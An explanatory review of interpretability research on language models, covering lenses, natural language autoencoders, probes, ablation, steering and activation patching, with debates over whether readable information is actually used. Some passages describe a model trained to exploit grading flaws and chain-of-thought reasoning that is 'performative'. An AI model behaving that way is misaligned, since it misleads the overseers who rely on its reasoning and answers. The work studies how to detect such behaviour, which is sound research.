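Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage with lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue. The model broke its new lines at about the right place, which requires some record of line length, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout. When the researchers asked how many characters were in a line, number tokens appeared in the readout at twenty positions and the model answered 46. The first readout therefore did not show information that was available to the model.

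A lens can miss things for several reasons. Its vocabulary consists of single tokens, so "prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads) can appear only as two separate words, "prompt" and "injection". Many models split numbers into digits, which leaves no token for twenty-two. The J-lens's output is also nearly unreadable in about the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack content that could be put into words or hold it in a form the lens can't read. Even in the layers where the lens works, the 25 or so words active at a time explain at most 10% of the variation in the hidden representations.

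If a concept is missing from the lens's readout, the strength of the evidence that the model doesn't represent it depends on how often the lens detects the concept when it is present. Suppose a researcher thinks a model is equally likely to represent France or not, and that the lens never outputs "France" by mistake. If the lens detects France in 95% of the cases where it is present, a readout without "France" lowers the probability that the model represents it from 50% to about 5%. If the lens detects it in only 10% of those cases, the probability falls to about 47%. Few studies measure this detection rate. A researcher could estimate it with questions for which other evidence shows that the model represents France, using the same layer, token position and style of prompt.

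### Do multilingual models "think in English"?

In 2024, Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 2 models as they completed prompts in languages other than English. In the middle layers, the English word for the answer was often more probable than the word in the right language, which overtook it only in the last few layers. The models may work in English and then translate, but this result alone doesn't establish that.

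Gurnee and colleagues applied a newer lens, the J-lens, to a newer model, Sonnet 4.5. They asked the model in Chinese for the antonym of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). At intermediate layers, the J-lens showed the English words "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers replaced "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" inside the model, the answer changed to 长 ("long"). They suggest that the model "in some sense" thinks in English and separately represents which language to answer in.

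Nanda raises two ways in which such results could be spurious. One is that token vectors differ in length, or norm. Suppose a hidden representation is equally aligned with the vectors for "big" and 大, but the vector for "big" is 20% longer. If 大 scores 10, "big" scores 12, and softmax makes "big" e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable. The readout would then rank the English word first even though the model has no bias towards either language.

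The other concerns shared directions. The vectors for "big" and 大 probably have much in common, since the words mean the same thing. In the simplest case, each is the sum of a meaning and a language:

"big" = BIG + English

大 = BIG + Chinese

A hidden representation that contains only BIG will then give both words high scores, and "big" may come first for some unrelated reason. This affects the intervention too. Exchanging "big" for "long" moves the representation along the difference between their vectors:

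(LONG + English) − (BIG + English) = LONG − BIG

Because the English part cancels out, the edit changes the meaning in every language at once. The model should therefore answer 长 whether it works in English or in concepts that belong to no language. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses the meaning of "big" to produce its answer, but it can't show that this meaning is English.

Other work has found that the language in the readout depends heavily on the lens. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compared lenses on open-ended text and found that the logit lens gave more probability to English, while the tuned lens favoured the languages of the task. Neither result establishes which language the model uses internally, because the tuned lens may be predicting the output language early. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on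 Chinese text, then applied both to the same hidden states. On Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses gave different top tokens for 64 to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer, compared with 1 to 10% for two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language. On 39 of 80 prompts for a Qwen model, the top token was in Latin script with the English lens and in Chinese with the Chinese one. Anthropic fitted its lens on text resembling its training data. If that text was mostly English, some of the English in the readout may come from the lens.

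Sometimes a token's language is unclear. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) used the logit lens on models that reason in Japanese, but could only classify tokens as English or non-English because Japanese and Chinese share so many characters.

The best evidence for an English default comes from *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), which used activation patching as well as the logit lens. It tracked how much probability the logit lens gave to English function words (small grammatical words) when the model was supposed to produce Norwegian Nynorsk. That probability rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. For Russian, the probability of Cyrillic script stayed at 5 to 10% through layer 23 and reached 97% at layer 33. Activation patching, which doesn't depend on reading out tokens, showed these changes starting at mostly the same layers.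 The researchers concluded that the middle layers set a default of English and other widely used languages in Latin script.

Nanda also thinks, on balance, that Anthropic's results point to English as the default, but suspects that Chinese models use a mixture. Nanda's team repeated the multilingual experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model, with the Chinese word for the intermediate concept as one of the baselines, and considered the replication successful. So a bias towards English in the middle layers is probably real in some models. It is still unclear whether the models reason with English words or with concepts that happen to lie closer to English words than to words in other languages.

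### A failed replication on GPT-2

Not everyone has found the J-lens better than the logit lens. An independent test on the two smallest versions of GPT-2 compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The J-lens ranked that token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 in the larger (355 million). In the early layers of the smaller model, the J-lens typically ranked it in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1 and 43.

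The code seems sound, since it reproduced the logit lens exactly when J was the identity matrix. Too little data probably isn't the explanation either. Refitting the lens on 150 passages instead of 30 changed almost nothing, and on Sonnet 4.5 the J-lens beat the other lenses at finding intermediate concepts with as few as 10 passages. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found that a lens fitted to Qwen3-VL-8B on 100 prompts had nearly the same structure across layers as one fitted on 1,000. Leaving out the first tokens of each passage improved the J-lens's average rank in GPT-2's early layers from 8,320 to 408, but it still lost everywhere.

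One variant, which kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J, scored best at 7 of 11 layers because it predicted filler, which is often a good guess. Across all 60 prompts, its top-ranked token was always one of the same nine, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

The main result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the J-lens also came last at predicting the next token on Sonnet 4.5, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. It is harder to explain why the J-lens was also worse at predicting each of the five tokens after that, since its formula includes effects on later positions. In the larger model, the gap tended to grow with distance. But neither test required the model to work out an intermediate concept without saying it, which is the kind of concept the J-lens is meant to find.

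GPT-2 would be a poor model in which to look for an intermediate concept. If a model can't do a two-step task without writing out the steps, there may be no such concept to find, in which case a lens that finds nothing is working correctly. A fair test needs a model that has been shown to do the task. Nanda's team built new test questions for this reason, but had mixed results even on a model with 27 billion parameters. The multilingual and misspelling tests replicated, while the poetry and arithmetic tests did not, perhaps because of experimental error or the model's weaker abilities. *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial chapter, reports six successes out of six on a model with 0.8 billion parameters, but it only read out words and made no interventions. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models, so anyone can now run larger comparisons. Until someone does, the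 GPT-2 result is a reason not to assume that the J-lens is the better choice for small models.

### Describing a vector in sentences

A ranked list of tokens can't express "the user is probably a Russian speaker writing in English". Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, can. An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden representation h and writes a description z, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only z and tries to recover h. Training rewards the pair for making this error small:

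loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

The researchers score quality by comparing this loss with the error from always guessing the average vector. A score of 0 means no better than that guess, and 1 means perfect recovery. Before the main training, they train both parts on another model's summaries of the input text, which yields a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't measure whether a description is true. Suppose the verbalizer described every vector from a text about France as "a text about cheese". The reconstructor could learn that "cheese" stands for France and recover the vector perfectly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general objection that reconstruction tests whether a description is sufficient to identify a vector, and a description can be sufficient while being wrong about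 what the vector does. An early experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, fits this view. The descriptions identified the right vector among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same vectors (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes of this sort and found little sign of them. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction, which suggests that reconstruction depends mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. But the descriptions often contained false claims about the input, and further training did not make these rarer. For a text on Korean historical records, the NLA's description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general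 theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to show whether any single claim was true.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that scores on all their tests improved early in training, but some got worse as training continued. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the objective, training the verbalizer against the whole range of vectors that fit a description. This slowed the growth of false claims.

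Researchers can easily catch false claims about the input by checking them against it, but it is harder to tell where a true claim came from. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, studied two older methods. Patchscopes inserts a hidden representation into a new prompt and lets a model complete it, and LIT trains a model to answer questions about hidden representations. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency. As an input-only baseline, the same kind of model answered from the original text.

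| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Neither method beat the baseline on average. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input text from Llama's hidden representations. Answers based on the recovered text were about as accurate as LIT's on most of the six kinds of question. Like a flexible probe, a verbalizer could therefore recover the word "champagne" from a vector and supply "France" from its own knowledge.

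Li and colleagues invented people and trained only the model under study on their biographies, to separate its knowledge from the verbalizer's. When a person's details matched what the name would suggest, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, this fell to 3%, and LIT's answers fitted the original details better than the shuffled ones the model had learned. The verbalizer's answers were apparently based on the names. Both methods scored zero on everything when the names and details were entirely made up. Part of that failure may lie in the hidden representations, since a linear probe was right only 18 to 38% of the time in a follow-up with at most ten possible answers per question.

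These experiments predate NLAs and used models with 8 billion parameters, so they don't show that NLAs have the same fault. But the verbalizer in an NLA begins as a copy of the model it describes, so the two contain nearly the same information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an NLA on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were graded. The model's training included an invented Oxford study about the flaws. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the flaws and sometimes named the study, although the NLA's own training text contained neither. These descriptions were very useful for the audit, but the verbalizer's starting weights already contained the information. The hidden representations did make some difference, since the mentions clustered at the token that opens the model's reply and were absent when the researchers trained NLAs on a later layer.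 It remains unknown how much of each description came from the vector and how much from the verbalizer.

Li and colleagues suggest testing verbalizers on inputs where the verbalizer and the model under study would give different answers. For the champagne question, a researcher could train the model under study to believe that champagne comes from Italy and leave the verbalizer unchanged. If the description then mentioned Italy, that information must have come from the hidden representation.

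## Is the information that can be read also used?

In the champagne example, a probe or a lens can find information about France in both models, even though Model B's answer doesn't depend on it. To tell the two models apart, a researcher has to change that information inside each model and see whether the answer changes.

### How researchers change a hidden representation

Let u be a direction of length 1 that carries France, taken for instance from the weights of a probe. Ablation subtracts the part of the hidden representation h that lies along u:

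h′ = h − (h · u)u

If h · u was 6, it is now 0, and everything at right angles to u is unchanged. Steering adds a direction v, such as one for Italy, at a strength α that the researcher chooses:

h′ = h + αv

The remaining layers then run as usual on the changed vector, and the researcher compares the output with that of an ordinary run.

Activation patching uses a second input instead of a direction. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used it on small arithmetic problems that models solved in writing. They ran a model on "A=1+B, B=2+4; A=?", whose answer is 7, and saved its hidden representations. Then they ran it on "A=2+B, B=1+3; A=?", whose answer is 6, and replaced its representations with the saved ones, one equation and four layers at a time. If the output changes from 6 to 7, the answer depends on something in the replaced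 block. The patch doesn't show which information matters, because it carries over everything that differs between the two problems in that block.

Anthropic's researchers wanted to exchange one concept for another and leave the rest alone. The J-lens gives each token its own direction in the hidden representation, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses these directions for a swap. To replace Spanish with French, put the two tokens' vectors side by side in a matrix V and compute

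c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. It finds the amounts of the two vectors that together come closest to h, which a simple dot product would get wrong because the vectors overlap. These amounts are the lens coordinates c, and σ exchanges them. For example:

h = 5 v(Spanish) + 1 v(French) + rest

h′ = 1 v(Spanish) + 5 v(French) + rest

The rest of h is at right angles to both vectors and doesn't change. The swap just adds 4 × (v(French) − v(Spanish)), so it hardly changes anything if h contains almost none of either vector.

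### Removing a property

In an early study, *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses grammatical properties, such as part of speech, to predict words by removing those properties from its hidden layers. A second probe can often recover a property after the first probe's direction is removed, so they repeated the removal. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, and trained a new one on what remained, until a probe did at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.

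Removing that much can damage a representation whatever is removed, so they also removed the same number of random directions. The original word-prediction accuracy in the table is high, about 94%, because BERT's input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after random removal | Word prediction after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
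| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The clearest evidence of use is for the 12 part-of-speech tags. Removing them lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct tags back and retrained the output layer, accuracy recovered fully, which suggests that the loss came mostly from removing the tags and not from other information removed with them. They also conclude that grammatical relations matter, but the evidence for this is weak. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors leaves only 30, and random removal did nearly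 as much harm.

The phrase boundaries were easy to read, but removing them did not make BERT worse at predicting words. BERT may still use them, because the researchers intervened at the end of the network, and they suggest that earlier layers may already have done whatever work required the boundaries. When they hid the word to be predicted, removing phrase endings lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. The method also removes only the information that a linear probe can find.

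### One piece of information, several tasks

Whether a model uses a piece of information can depend on what someone has asked it to do. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short prose passages whose language was obvious but never named. They set several tasks on each passage and swapped the passage's language for another across the tokens of the question. These are the results for a Spanish passage:

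| Task | Ordinary answer | After swapping Spanish for French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

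The researchers group the author, greeting and currency questions as one kind of task, flexible inference, so there are four kinds in all. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all four. Across eight passages, when the model had to name the language or infer something from it, the answer changed to match the swapped-in language on essentially every trial. The swap had little effect on continuing the passage or detecting a foreign sentence. In the last row, the foreign sentence was French. If the model had found it by comparing each sentence with the "Spanish" that the lens reads, changing that to "French" should have made it miss the sentence.

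A model that continues a passage in fluent Spanish must be using the fact that the passage is Spanish. The swap therefore shows only that continuation doesn't depend on this particular record of the language. The model may also represent the language in other directions, or draw on the words of the passage, which the swap didn't change. It could have used these sources when naming the language too, but its answers followed the swap. Eight passages is a small sample, but the results for the two tasks differ sharply.

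The line-length experiment described earlier shows the reverse case, in which the model breaks lines using information that is missing from the readout. Over eleven passages, the researchers compared line breaking with two questions about the same text, and swapped every count in the forties for the matching one in the sixties. The swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 when it was asked how long a line was, and from F to S when it was asked only for the first letter of that number. Numbers appeared in the readout at even more positions for the first-letter question, although the model never wrote one. The swap did not move the line breaks, but this result adds little, since a swap has almost nothing to exchange when neither number is present.

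A readout can also capture the part of a representation that matters for a task even if that part is small. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They built a vector for each concept from the hidden representation just before the model began to answer the request "Tell me about" that concept. They then split each vector into a part made of a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. Swapping it for another concept's J-lens part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. A probe trained on the remainder might well identify the concept perfectly, but the model hardly relied on that part to name it.

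A broader ablation also harmed some tasks much more than others. At each position, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions, except those for words the model was already likely to output. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero, but sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were essentially unaffected. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below that of a smaller model, Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, perhaps because it no longer had to hold them internally.

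### Which parts of a probe's direction matter

Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, the model may use only some of the information the probe reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was told to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. At layer 20, the probe scored a true statement higher than a false one 98% of the time.

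They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each hidden representation as a sum of relatively few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each direction dᵢ is called a feature, and fᵢ is how active it is on the current input. This dictionary had 16,384 features. A probe with weights w then gives the score

w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w · dᵢ)

so a feature's contribution is its activity times its alignment with the probe. The researchers ranked the features by alignment alone, and again by how much a tiny change in each would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. They then ablated sets of features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ for each one.

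Ablating 16 features near the top of both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating an equally large set that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6%, and ablating a random set flipped 1%. Ablating the probe-only features changed the probe's own score much more than ablating the shared ones did, even though it changed far fewer of the model's answers. The model still answered with a valid "True" or "False" every time.

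The difference was smaller in a stricter test, in which the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and measured the effect on the other half. The shared set flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only set 8.5%. The output's sensitivity to the shared features doesn't alone explain their larger effect. The researchers chose them partly for that sensitivity, but ablating just the 16 features to which the output was most sensitive flipped only about 5% of answers.

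The experiment also doesn't show that probes are useless for finding what a model relies on. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18% of answers. Removing 16 features chosen for both their alignment with the probe and their activity flipped almost as many, 17.6%. Ranking features by alignment alone did badly because a feature can align with the probe but rarely be active.

The role of the shared features is less clear. In one run of 800 statements, the model initially answered "True" to 710 and "False" to 90. Ablating the features flipped 86 of the "True" answers (12%) and 4 of the "False" ones (4%). Tiwari and colleagues treat the gap between 86 and 4 as a sign of consistent causal control, but the gap between the rates is much smaller. Ablation also made the model less accurate, so removing these features did not make it honest. The study covers one layer of one model.

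### When steering does nothing

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) reports a much wider gap between what probes can read and what the model uses. Xun tested Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. The tests covered six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000, on four kinds of task. At all eight points, linear probes could read the target variable almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.990, where guessing gives 0.5.

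Xun then steered each copy along its probe's direction, adding a vector of length 1 at the layer and position the probe had read. The outcome was the change in the answer's score relative to its nearest competitor, compared with the effect of random vectors of the same length:

z = (effect − average random effect) / standard deviation of random effects

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training step, z was between −2 and 2, so the probe's direction had no more effect than a random one. In four combinations, all within the first 2,000 steps, pushing towards the answer made it significantly less likely. The only significant positive effect was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000. About two of 48 tests would fall outside this range by chance, so the positive result may be noise.

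These results don't rule out that the models use the information the probes read. The edit was small and confined to one place, and the model may hold the same information at other positions or layers. Xun argues that this is the most direct test of whether a direction that is good for reading information is also good for writing it, and reports that stronger edits had no more effect. But the largest effect anywhere was 0.016 on the answer-score scale, while a typical random edit shifted the score by about 0.03 in the two largest models, so the test could have missed a small effect.

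The bigger problem is that the probes succeeded very early in training. At step 1,000, the 12-billion-parameter model's own answer scores barely distinguished right from wrong (0.524, where guessing gives 0.5), yet its probe was nearly perfect. A model that has learned so little is unlikely to have computed the answer. The probe may instead be detecting a surface feature of the prompt, such as a word or layout that goes with each label. This is more plausible because the tasks were controlled contrasts in the format of the answer. If so, the lack of a steering effect is expected, and the gap is weak evidence about whether models use what they have learned. Probing the untrained network would help settle this, but the comparison begins at step 1,000.

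Stronger edits do work in other settings. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tested relations such as "Paris is part of France", using only facts that the models answered correctly. To make a model place Paris in Germany, they subtracted a direction for France and added one for Germany at every layer, scaled to the length of the hidden representation. In Llama 3.1 8B, this made the new parent (here Germany) more likely than the old one in 56% of cases, against 0.14% for random directions of the same size. The new parent became the top choice among the possible answers in 31% of cases.

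Readability was still a poor predictor of which edits would work. For the classification of living things, a linear readout recovered the right parent 80% of the time in Qwen3 14B, but steering succeeded in only 12% of cases. In Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90% and 65%. A method fitted to one subject, such as places, could often still read relations in another, such as people, but its edits there mostly failed. These results support the general warning in *Lagged Coupling*, though much of its near-total lack of steering effects is probably due to the edit and tasks it used. Both failed and successful edits can also have other explanations, which the next section discusses.

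### Answers that can be read before the reasoning ends

When a model writes out its reasoning, a probe that can read the final answer near the start doesn't by itself show that the answer is already fixed and that the remaining reasoning has no effect on it. The model may not be using the information that the probe reads.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. The first was a probe that takes a weighted average of the hidden representations so far, which they used because a linear probe on a single token did little better than chance. The second was forced answering, in which they cut the reasoning short and made the model choose. The third was another language model that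 read only the text.

On MMLU, a benchmark that mostly tests recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, predictions from the probe, forced answering and the text all began near chance and improved gradually. In one MMLU response, about the term "New World Order", the probe assigned over 90% probability to the eventual answer before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The researchers call this "performative" reasoning. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident cut token use on MMLU by 68% and kept 97% of the original performance.

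Results for smaller models also depend on the task. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) trained probes on representations taken before the first word of reasoning. The probes scored at least 0.988 in all five models on questions about anachronisms. They scored between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped most.

On a two-step arithmetic problem from Kudo and colleagues, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B found the final value at most 18% of the time before the written solution began, and always during it. The probe could already find the intermediate value B about half the time while the model read the question. But patching the representations there had almost no effect on the value of B that the model later wrote, while patching the step just before B in the written solution did change it. For B, the model therefore relied on what it had just written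 rather than on the partial result the probe could find earlier.

A simpler reason an answer may be readable is that the model is about to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles in which the model goes through several candidate answers. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 97% of the time. A second probe at the same position identified the eventual answer 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing. In the model's conclusion, the final answer could be read no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it there, but 86% of the time one token before.

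A less controlled test replaced the whole layer-20 representation just before a mention with one from before a different candidate. The next name changed to that candidate in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%, against 0.3% with no intervention. The candidate could be read from the representation, and the model used it to choose the next name but not the final answer.

An upcoming mention can't explain every case in which a probe reads the answer early. When Han and colleagues switched to MMLU questions and Qwen3-8B, with a probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*, the final answer was easier to read than the next option the model would mention. Before the model had mentioned any option, the probe's accuracy on the final answer was already 40 percentage points above the baseline. The model, task and probe all changed at once, and an attempt to separate their effects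 failed because some of the probes didn't train properly.

But even when a final answer can be read early, it may be only the model's current best guess. In another of the MMLU responses, to a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in one option rose to 90%. That option was right only for Python 2, and once the model had written this, both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Forced answering has the same limitation, since it shows the answer the model would give if stopped at that point, not whether further reasoning could change it.

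*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) finds that a model's confidence often jumps in a single step, well before its reasoning ends, and that its answer then stays stable. The paper calls the later steps epiphenomenal because they leave the answer's probability unchanged. But a check that finds no mistake also leaves the probability unchanged, even if the model would have revised its answer after finding one. To distinguish such checks from steps that have no effect, a researcher could insert a mistake, or a good argument for another option, after the supposed decision and let the model continue. If the answer regularly changes, the model had not yet decided.

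## Does changing a representation settle what it does?

Suppose a researcher replaces a model's representation of France with its representation of Italy, and the model's answer to the champagne question changes from Paris to Rome. This supports claim 2, because changing the representation changed the output. It supports claim 3 less strongly, even though the two-step strategy predicts Rome, because the edit may have put the model into a state that no ordinary question produces, and in that state the model may use parts that are normally inactive. Claim 4, that the two-step route normally produces the answer, needs even more evidence, because a strong edit can override a direct association.

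### A patch that works through an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a patch can produce the expected answer by a route the model doesn't normally use.

Suppose one component of the model holds h = (h₁, h₂). h₁ is 3 for French products and −3 for Italian ones, but nothing later in the network uses it. The component adds 2h₂ to the lead of Paris over Rome, but h₂ is 0 for every product, so it normally adds nothing. The rest of the network supplies a lead of 3 for French products and −3 for Italian ones.

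The researcher now patches this component along a single direction, the diagonal v = (1/√2, 1/√2), from an Italian question into a French one. The patch changes h only along v, until it matches the source there:

h′ = h + (v · h_source − v · h)v

Here v · h is 3/√2 and v · h_source is −3/√2, so

h′ = (3, 0) − (6/√2)(1/√2, 1/√2) = (0, −3)

The component now adds 2 × (−3) = −6, and the lead becomes 3 − 6 = −3. The model answers Rome, with the same lead it would have on a real Italian question.

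The diagonal captures the difference between the countries through h₁ and affects the answer through h₂, which is normally inactive. Patching either one alone changes nothing, because h₁ is disconnected from the output and h₂ is 0 in both runs. Even replacing the whole component, (3, 0) with (−3, 0), leaves the answer at Paris.

Transformers have many dimensions available for such combinations. Each layer contains a feed-forward block, which expands the vector it receives into a longer one and then compresses the result. In the smallest GPT-2, the block compresses 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the longer vector are disconnected from the output.

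Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in this model, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary". Earlier work had traced how GPT-2 predicts it. Some attention heads, the units that carry information between positions, signal which of the two name positions to avoid, and later heads copy the other name. The feed-forward block of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but had seemed to contribute little.

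The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it makes the model behave as if the names had been swapped. They trained one direction in the feed-forward block and another in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's lead for the right name. A reduction of 100% means the lead disappeared on average.

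| Location | Trained direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and patching the whole block made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The researchers could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. No part of the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so the researchers instead removed whatever the name-copying heads don't read.

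### The reply, and what remains of the problem

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it also rejects directions that everyone agrees are genuine.

Their example is a toy network from the original paper, in which the third number in the layer carries the input to the output. An input x gives h = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Because the output depends on h only through the combination (0, 2, 1), even the third number's direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a patch that should raise the output from 1 to 5 then raises it only to 1.8. The same calculation for the suspicious diagonal gives 2.6, so the genuine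 direction does worse on the test. Rescaling what is left to length 1 doesn't help, because patching along either direction then raises the output to the full 5.

The objection holds for the toy network. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the layer's coordinates swaps the directions' roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the feed-forward block with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. The GPT-2 result also doesn't depend on this test alone, because patching the whole block failed too. The block could contain two real signals about name position that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that so many blocks would contain such pairs.

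Wu and colleagues also question the size of the effect. The patch in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they read as a failure to find any structure. A patch can halve a lead without changing any answers, for example by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. However, several components usually contribute to an answer in GPT-2, so removing nearly half of the lead by patching just one is a large effect.

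Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues had also found directions that made a larger GPT-2 place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. The training may have fitted each direction to produce just one particular answer. In the experiment with names, Makelov and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the directions on new names and sentence templates.

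The argument doesn't establish how often real patches work this way. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this by adding unused pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so they didn't change the models' behaviour, but an edit could activate them. The researchers switched them off to see which successful edits had depended on them.

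One task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". When the planted pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on those pathways. On a second task, which was to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, the share ranged from 0.2% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. A search that rewards only the right answer will use a pathway that the model doesn't use if that is easier than using the model's own.

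In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found little sign of this. For standard kinds of patching, including ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on unusual activity in later layers. They then prevented DAS from using the direction it had first found and the main direction in which the representations vary. It still succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and none of those successes looked suspicious. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of its 154 successes on the agreement task looked suspicious.

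These figures cover only the pathways the check can detect. The check detected 80 to 94% of wrong-route successes when planted pathways drove single units out of range, but at most 2.6% when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unusual. Makelov and colleagues appear to have identified a real danger for methods that search for a direction, but there is little evidence so far that it explains ordinary patching results on these simple tasks.

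### Edits outside the normal range

In the two-number example, the patch moved the component to (0, −3), a state it never takes for any product. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common interventions often move representations outside their usual range. This can be harmless if later layers ignore whatever is unusual, but it is a problem when the unusual part produces the answer.

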